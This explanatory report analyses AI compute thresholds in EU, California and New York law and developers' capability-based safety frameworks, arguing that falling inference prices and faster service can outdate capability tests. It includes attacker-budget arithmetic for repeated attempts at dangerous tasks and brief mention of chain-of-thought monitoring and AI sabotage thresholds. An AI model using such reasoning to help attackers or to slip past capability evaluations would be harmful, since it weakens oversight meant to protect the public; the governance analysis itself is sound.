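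Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

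### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission would not treat a quantized model as a new one if the model's provider did the quantizing. Under the guidelines, everything the provider does to develop a model from the start of its main training run onward counts as part of the same model. The compute for later training is therefore added to the original total, and a provider whose model started below 10^25 floating-point operations must keep tracking the total.

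The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The new provider then has to document only its own changes. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present.

Inference can also count towards training compute. If a provider uses a model to generate text, keeps that text private, and trains on it, the guidelines include the computation used to generate it. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The guidelines exclude computation spent on tests and on failed experiments whose only use was what researchers learned from them.

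### The compute and revenue tests in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. These developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

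SB 53 places more duties on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The revenue test matters only for developers that have passed the compute test. SB 53 does not cover a company with $10 billion in revenue if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A company with $100 million in revenue has the basic duties if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

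Faster or cheaper hardware would have mattered more under two earlier American rules. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Critics objected that falling prices would push more and more models over it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Legislators then added a second condition, that training cost at least $100 million. A $150 million run would therefore be covered, but the same run would not be once the price of computation had halved.

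President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also had a reporting rule for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the rule's limits as 10^20 operations a second and a network speed of 100 gigabits a second. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach the first limit. With chips twice as fast, it would need 50,000, so a chip upgrade alone could have made a cluster subject to the rule.

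### A model below the line with 100 times more inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and later gives it 100 times more inference compute on each task. By Ord's exchange rate, and if the gains do not level off first, the model could perform like one trained with 8 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well over the EU's threshold and possibly over the American one.

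| Law | Duties for this model before | Change with 100 times more inference |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties for general-purpose models | None automatically, but the Commission could designate the model |
| California's SB 53 | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | None |

The table simplifies the EU case. In principle, a model has systemic risk as soon as its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. But according to the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only when a model passes a compute threshold, unless the Commission adopts further rules. The developer in the example would therefore normally have no new duties until the Commission designated the model.

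The standard for designation also depends on how a model compares with the most advanced ones. If other developers gave their leading models 100 times more inference too, the example model might be no closer to the most advanced ones than before.

The result is the same if a customer runs the extra inference, since the customer has not trained the model. It would be different if the developer used the inference to produce private training data. Suppose the developer trains on one in every ten tokens the model writes. Each token kept then takes 10 × 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate and 6 × 10^11 to train on, or 2.6 × 10^12 in total. The model would pass 10^25 FLOP after training on about 385 billion such tokens.

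A developer this close to the threshold also has to consider the error in its estimate. If 9 × 10^24 is accurate only to within 30%, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

In the EU, inference compute matters only once a model falls under the stricter rules, either because its training compute has passed the threshold or because the Commission has decided that they apply. Ord points out that the Code of Practice, which most developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to account for inference compute when they assess the most advanced models. An evaluator would therefore consider what such a model can do with a large token budget.

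### Whether training compute still identifies the right models

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, criticised these limits in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also argues that a threshold does not account for abilities that come from how people use a model after training.

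Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Few operators could afford this for every request, but more might be able to for a handful of important tasks. Someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, for instance, may need only a few good answers, so Ord thinks more models could become dangerous in such a person's hands.

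Ord sees limits to this argument. The gains from inference often level off, although developers keep finding ways to delay this. He also expects the most capable models to be heavily trained, because heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too. He would adjust the thresholds rather than abolish them.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter. Exceeding the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should help determine which safeguards are appropriate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), which Heim co-wrote, adds that a threshold should come with a way to update it.

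Training compute is a practical filter partly because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, while nobody can test the model's capabilities until afterward. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that training compute is fairly easy to define and verify, and that a compute threshold exempts small developers, who cannot pay for the largest training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that officials could track the chips and energy needed for bigger training runs, and use scaling laws to predict roughly what the next model could do.

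The defence works well for harmless models that exceed the threshold, since their developers mainly face some extra paperwork and testing. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter misses models that need examination. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models. SB 53 includes no such power, and Ord observes that California could not switch to a capability test under the current law.

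A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Ansari reports that the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues, whose work he cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. This would exempt many models that are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also let models that rely on inference use more training compute without crossing the threshold. Other researchers have described further gaps in the thresholds, and most favour using other tests alongside training compute rather than dropping it.

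### Counting inference compute

The simplest change would be to add inference compute to the training total, but the sum would mostly measure how much people use the model. If 300 million people each used the example model for 1,000 tokens a day, it would perform 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and its total would pass 10^25 in under 17 days without the model becoming any more capable. A single attempt at a very hard task, using 100 million tokens, would add only 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/3,000 of a day's ordinary use.

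A more useful rule would limit the computation used for each task. The company that serves the model could measure this from its own records, but it would have to decide where a task begins and ends when a customer spreads one project over many conversations. For an open model, only whoever runs it would have these records.

Ord suggests a rule that doesn't require measuring inference. The law could cover every model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model with more than 10^24 FLOP that was further trained for heavy inference. The developer could report both facts from its training records, and the example model would be covered if it had been trained to reason at length. Ord cautions that such a rule would be more complex and would blur a clear line. Developers now train most leading models to reason at length, so 10^24 FLOP would probably become the effective limit.

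Another possibility is to test what models can do with a large inference budget, as some developers already do under their own safety policies. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition of frontier models that it could update over time. Someone would still have to choose which models to test and pay for the tests.

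### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. They argue that an AI system's abilities and risks increasingly come from its scaffold and from the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on one property of the model will soon be out of date. Their rules would cover a company once its annual spending on AI research and development, or on computation, passed a certain amount. They compare this to American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

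If the example model belonged to a company of this size, the rules would apply before and after the increase in inference. They could also cover matters unrelated to any particular model, such as how the company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff. Ord sees another advantage. A company might greatly improve a model in private, and rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not reveal this in time.

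Regulators would have to measure spending, which companies already record and auditors can check. They would need to define AI research and decide whether money spent on running models for customers also counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems, so regulators would have few companies to watch.

The main weakness is that a small company or criminal group could run someone else's open model with a great deal of inference and remain outside the rules. Cheaper hardware would also loosen a spending limit, while it could bring more companies under a FLOP limit. If the price of computation halved, a company could use twice as much before reaching the spending limit, and more companies could afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

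### Who could check the figures

Regulators currently rely on developers' own figures for training compute. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had set up an independent technical way to verify those figures. His paper on hardware rates several possible methods.

| Method | Who has the data | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Cloud company | Available now | Miss private computers and work split between companies |
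| Software that recognises AI training from chip activity | Cloud company | Available now if customers cooperate | Untested against customers who try to disguise their work |
| Electricity use | Data-centre operator | Available now for rough estimates | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Counters built into chips | Chip owner or regulator, depending on the design | Needs research | Up to 4 years to develop and another 4 to spread |

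The software in the second row identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model. Checking inference would be harder because a training run is one long job for one large customer, while a cloud company may handle huge numbers of short inference requests from many customers, often sent by other programs. Ord adds that operators can spread inference over many smaller data centres, so watching only the largest ones would miss much of it.

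Ansari's September 2026 paper, *Beyond Training*, examines twenty ways to govern inference, in three groups: monitoring what a system does, verifying claims about it, and enforcing limits. These methods would require different measurements. A cloud company could check its customers' identities and record how much they use, while an inspector could check that a company is running the model it claims to run. Reading a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble is another form of verification, but it works only if people can read the reasoning.

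He found that major companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of the twenty. His rating covers only whether the technology is in commercial use, not whether it would work as regulation. He judged none of the twenty adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove limits the developer built into the weights, although the cloud company's controls may remain.

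The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

Monitoring inference would also reduce users' privacy, because records of individual requests can reveal what millions of people ask, whereas records of a training run reveal what a developer is doing. Cloud companies still could not see models that people run on their own machines, which will be able to run more capable models for longer as consumer hardware improves.

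## Developers' safety limits based on tested capability

Some large developers set their own limits based on what a model can do in tests rather than how much compute went into training it. Each limit, called a capability threshold, describes a dangerous ability, and the developer promises certain safeguards once tests or other evidence show that a model has it. A model's performance depends partly on how many tokens it may use, so a model can stay below a threshold in one test and reach it with the same weights in a later test that allows more tokens.

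OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what they should be.

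Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and for automated research. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't follow them.

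Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. The company's web page about the policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, calls for detecting when a model reaches those levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which would include the time after release. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

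### What OpenAI tests and when it tests again

OpenAI says its tests should approximate the most that the attacker in its threat model could get a model to do. The testers use the most capable system settings and the best scaffolds available, with a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning the model, because an attacker could do the same.

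These rules do not set a number of tokens or attempts. "The most capable settings" might mean maximum effort on a single attempt, or the best of a thousand attempts. OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to use a model. It considers this uncertainty when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, but the framework gives no formula for how much to allow for it.

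OpenAI's framework requires new tests for a new frontier model. It also requires them for an existing model if OpenAI changes the conditions of its use so much that the earlier report on its capabilities no longer reasonably applies. The framework's examples of such changes are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. It doesn't mention speed or price. The launch of the Ultrafast service for GPT-5.6 Sol may or may not count as a significant change. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

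OpenAI's Preparedness Framework normally requires no extra safety measures when OpenAI quantizes a model that was below the High capability threshold. This is reasonable with respect to accuracy, because quantization rarely improves it. But a quantized model is usually cheaper to run, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money.

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra changed as testing continued. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before from several days of internal tests and expert judgement. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, citing further evidence and additional evaluations. The finding applies to Astra "with the right tools and access", so it describes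 a complete system, not just the model's weights.

In May, OpenAI said in an announcement about new legal requirements that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic's rule for growth in effective compute

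Anthropic once had a numerical rule for when to test again, based on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer uses twice as much training compute and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute grows fourfold.

| Version | When to test | Margin below the threshold | Effort in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Four times the effective compute, or three months | Six times the effective compute | 1% of compute |
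| 2.0 (2024) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements after training | No fixed number | Match the efforts of likely attackers |
| 3.4 (2026) | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | No fixed number | Significant effort, with no fixed amount |

The two numbers in the first version are consistent with each other. If a model could grow sixfold before reaching the threshold, and Anthropic tested it again after fourfold growth, the model could still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching the threshold.

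More inference could use up that margin without changing effective compute. Ord estimates that ten times more inference improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. At that rate, a sixfold gain would take between 6 and 43 times more inference. The comparison is rough because effective compute is not quite the same as pre-training compute, and the gains from inference can level off. But a developer that moved from 5-million-token tests to 50-million-token tasks could use up the whole margin if inference helps as much as the high end of Ord's estimate.

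If the 1% rule meant 1% of training compute, it would have allowed large tests. For the example model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 1% is 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is enough for 300 billion tokens, or 6,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each. The amount would also grow with training compute. But the rule sets only how much compute goes to testing, and a poor scaffold can waste most of it.

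Anthropic dropped both numbers and the three-month interval in October 2024. It said the science of testing could not support a precise margin, and that specific methods might become outdated. It had also found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures to follow the original policy. One round of tests finished three days late. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests did not use chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N (making N attempts and keeping the best). Anthropic judged that it probably had not underestimated its models' capabilities by much.

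The missing techniques are a more serious fault than the delay. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, either technique can be worth more than the sixfold margin the tests were meant to establish. But those estimates come from other kinds of task and don't show how far off Anthropic's results were.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its abilities were judged "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.0 replaced the compute-based schedule with Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some internal ones. Each report sets out the evidence about the models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk.

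Anthropic now reviews a released model every three to six months even if its weights have not changed, which gives it a regular occasion to consider cheaper tokens or faster chips. But the policy does not require it to repeat the tests at a larger budget. Between reports, a new analysis is due only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, so a fall in the price of running an old model does not require one.

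### Thresholds that depend on cost or speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a cost condition. One way to reach it is for AI models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which the policy explains as within a factor of 5.

Suppose a researcher costs $100 an hour, and an AI system can do all of the same work for $1,000. The system is too expensive to meet the condition. If new chips halve the price of its tokens, the work costs $500 and the system meets the condition with the same weights. To know how close it is to this threshold, a developer would have to track the price of inference as well as test scores.

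The other way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the speed means two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still grew threefold, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years' normal progress. A company that reached 81-fold growth by buying 27 times more compute would not meet the condition, because automation would not have caused the acceleration.

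Slower growth in hardware could also delay reaching this threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if the overall rate of progress stays constant, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. The tools might only be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, and Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the point at which progress starts to accelerate by itself.

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to cause an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the wall-clock time that such progress took in 2024, and to sustain this pace for several months. Faster chips could speed up both the model's own work and the experiments it runs. If they speed up only the model's work, and experiments take half of the original time, the whole cycle can't become more than twice as fast. OpenAI would have to decide how much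 of an improvement came from the model and how much came from the chips.

These thresholds are hard to test. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. METR later reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

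Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's amended prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the testing and safety report released with the model), dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

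As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research. The difference may affect whether Anthropic has to get an outside review. Its policy requires one when a Risk Report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. A forecast about later models may not be enough to require a review.

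### A test result that goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous task takes a model 50 million tokens per attempt. At $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs $500. If the price falls tenfold, each attempt costs $50, but the model's weights and its chance of success per attempt stay the same.

An attacker with $10,000 could afford 20 attempts at the old price and 200 at the new one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 18% to 87%. This calculation again assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. Recognising a success is easy for someone breaking into a computer but much harder for someone designing a weapon, who might have to build each design to find out whether it works.

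A poorer attacker gains even more. At the old price, $200 buys 20 million tokens, which is too few for a single attempt, but at the new price it buys enough for four attempts. A test that stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have produced no successes at either price, and its readers might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

How soon the result goes out of date depends on how fast prices fall. The rates below are illustrations.

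| Yearly fall in price | Cost of an attempt after six months | Time until an attempt costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $289 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | $158 | 12 months |
| 50-fold | $71 | 7 months |

With a threefold fall a year, a test result's margin shrinks by less than half between two Risk Reports six months apart. With a fiftyfold fall a year, it shrinks by a factor of seven, which is more than Anthropic's old sixfold margin if that margin is counted in tokens.

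Estimates of price decline can track either the price of tokens from a single model or the lowest price of reaching a given test score. The second can fall faster because users can switch to a newer and smaller model, and it is what Epoch AI means when it says that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. A developer deciding whether its old test of one model still holds needs the single-model price, while a government asking how many people could carry out an attack with any available model needs the lowest price across models.

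Neither price applies exactly to someone who has stolen a model's weights or downloaded an open model. That person pays for chips and electricity, not the developer's list price and the profit included in it. A developer could therefore raise its prices without making such an attacker's work more expensive.

Speed matters as well as price. At 33 tokens a second, writing 50 million tokens takes about 17 and a half days, and at 14 times that speed it takes 30 hours. (A real attempt would be quicker, because much of the token budget usually goes on text that the model rereads, which chips process in parallel.) If the owner of a network takes a week to repair a flaw, only the faster attempt would finish before the repair.

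### How large a budget the testers should use

The argument for very large test budgets is that a capability threshold is meant to warn of rare and severe harm, so budgets should reflect what an attacker might spend, not what most customers do. Under OpenAI's framework, testers are already supposed to match the attacker in the threat model. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for which $500 is a trivial expense. The policy's example is a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities.

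The right testing budget differs between thresholds, even within one policy. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns individuals or groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. They may have little money and be unable to build a good scaffold. A test with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens could be realistic for them but far too small for a well-resourced team.

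But matching a rich attacker's budget is not enough to show that the attacker would fail. An attacker with $1 million can make 2,000 attempts at $500 each. For the chance of any success to stay below 5%, each attempt must have less than about a 1 in 39,000 chance of succeeding. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, testers would need about 117,000 attempts with no successes, which would cost $58 million.

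Even if tokens become cheaper, the testers still have to outspend the attacker by a factor of 58. A tenfold fall in price gives both sides ten times as many attempts for the same money, $58 million for the testers and $1 million for the attacker. No developer could run tests on this scale for every dangerous task and every release, so the evidence must partly come from elsewhere. For example, testers can measure how often the model completes the separate steps of an attack, or ask experts where its failed attempts went wrong.

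The objection about cost has some merit. OpenAI's framework says that reasoning methods allow more frequent releases, so developers need automated tests they can repeat quickly. Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval also suggests that a demanding schedule can make each round of tests worse. Money spent on another thousand attempts at one task cannot also pay for testing a different kind of attack, or for improving a scaffold that might raise the success rate of every attempt.

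The other objection is that the largest tests overstate ordinary risk. OpenAI's testers use the best tools they have and a model that rarely refuses, while customers get a model that refuses many dangerous requests. OpenAI may also notice an account that spends days on an attack. A 30% success rate in the test therefore does not mean that 30% of real criminals' attempts would succeed.

This is true, but the capability test is not meant to estimate that figure. OpenAI considers separately whether its safeguards would stop someone from using the ability, and it can hardly judge them without first knowing what the system can do. The objection matters more when a very expensive test leads to safeguards that burden everyone. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of compute. At that rate, a company would need a fifth more chips to serve the same customers, which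 is a large expense if the danger exists only at budgets no plausible attacker has.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores at which the model may have a dangerous ability. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI could limit the cost of testing by using small token budgets for the automated tests and reserving the largest for the deep dives.

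The indicative threshold would have to be lower for a test with a smaller token budget. Suppose a success rate of 30% at 500 million tokens would be a concern, and the rate rises by 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. The threshold at 5 million tokens should then be 6%, because that budget is two tenfold steps smaller. But the curve for a single task is S-shaped, so a test with a small budget might show 0% for a task that the model would usually complete with 50 times more tokens. It is safer to use many tasks of different lengths and run at least a few attempts at the full budget.

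### A limit with a curve and a retest date

A developer could publish the whole capability curve instead of one score. Suppose tests of a released model give these success rates on a set of dangerous tasks.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | $50 | $5 |
| 50 million | 8% | $500 | $50 |
| 500 million | 26% | $5,000 | $500 |

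The developer might promise to add stronger safeguards before anyone with $500 can reach a 20% success rate on a single attempt. At $10 per million tokens, $500 buys 50 million tokens, enough for an 8% success rate, so the model is below the limit. At $1 per million, it buys 500 million tokens, enough for a 26% success rate, which puts the model above the limit.

The curve also gives the price at which the model reaches the limit. The success rate rises by 18 points between 50 and 500 million tokens. If it rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget, it reaches 20% at about 232 million tokens, which is two thirds of the way between those budgets on a logarithmic scale. $500 buys that many tokens once the price falls to about $2.15 per million. This takes 8 months if prices fall tenfold a year, 17 months if they fall threefold, and less than 5 months if they fall fiftyfold.

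The developer should choose a retest date earlier than this, because its estimate of the price trend may be wrong and a better scaffold could raise the whole curve in the meantime. If it plans for a tenfold yearly fall, it might set the date at six months. To guard against a faster fall, it might also add a rule that brings the review forward if the price drops below $3 per million. The date would ensure a review even if the price stayed the same.

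A change in price alone would not require new runs. The developer could look up the new budget on the existing curve, provided the original tests covered a large enough budget. In the example, someone had to pay $5,000 per attempt to produce the last row, before most attackers could afford that much. A new scaffold or more fine-tuning would require new runs, because it could change the success rate at every budget.

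For others to use the curve, the developer would also need to report the model version, the scaffold, the effort setting and how often the model refused. The developer would need to specify whether the token count included text the model reread, how many attempts the testers made at each task, and whether they counted one success among many attempts or the average. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the scaffold and the effort setting alone can affect scores.

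Safety limits need to account for repeated attempts. At $10 per million tokens, a person with $10,000 could make 20 attempts at 50 million tokens each. If every task had an 8% chance of success per attempt, the person would have an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. Spending the same money on two attempts at 500 million tokens each would give a 45% chance. A limit for a single attempt would not account for this, so the developer would do better to set the limit for an attacker's total spending and assume that the attacker divides the money in the most effective way.

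For tasks with a deadline, the developer could draw a second curve with hours instead of tokens on the horizontal axis. A faster service would move the model along this curve even if the price stayed the same. Launching a mode such as Ultrafast could then bring forward the retest, as a price cut could.
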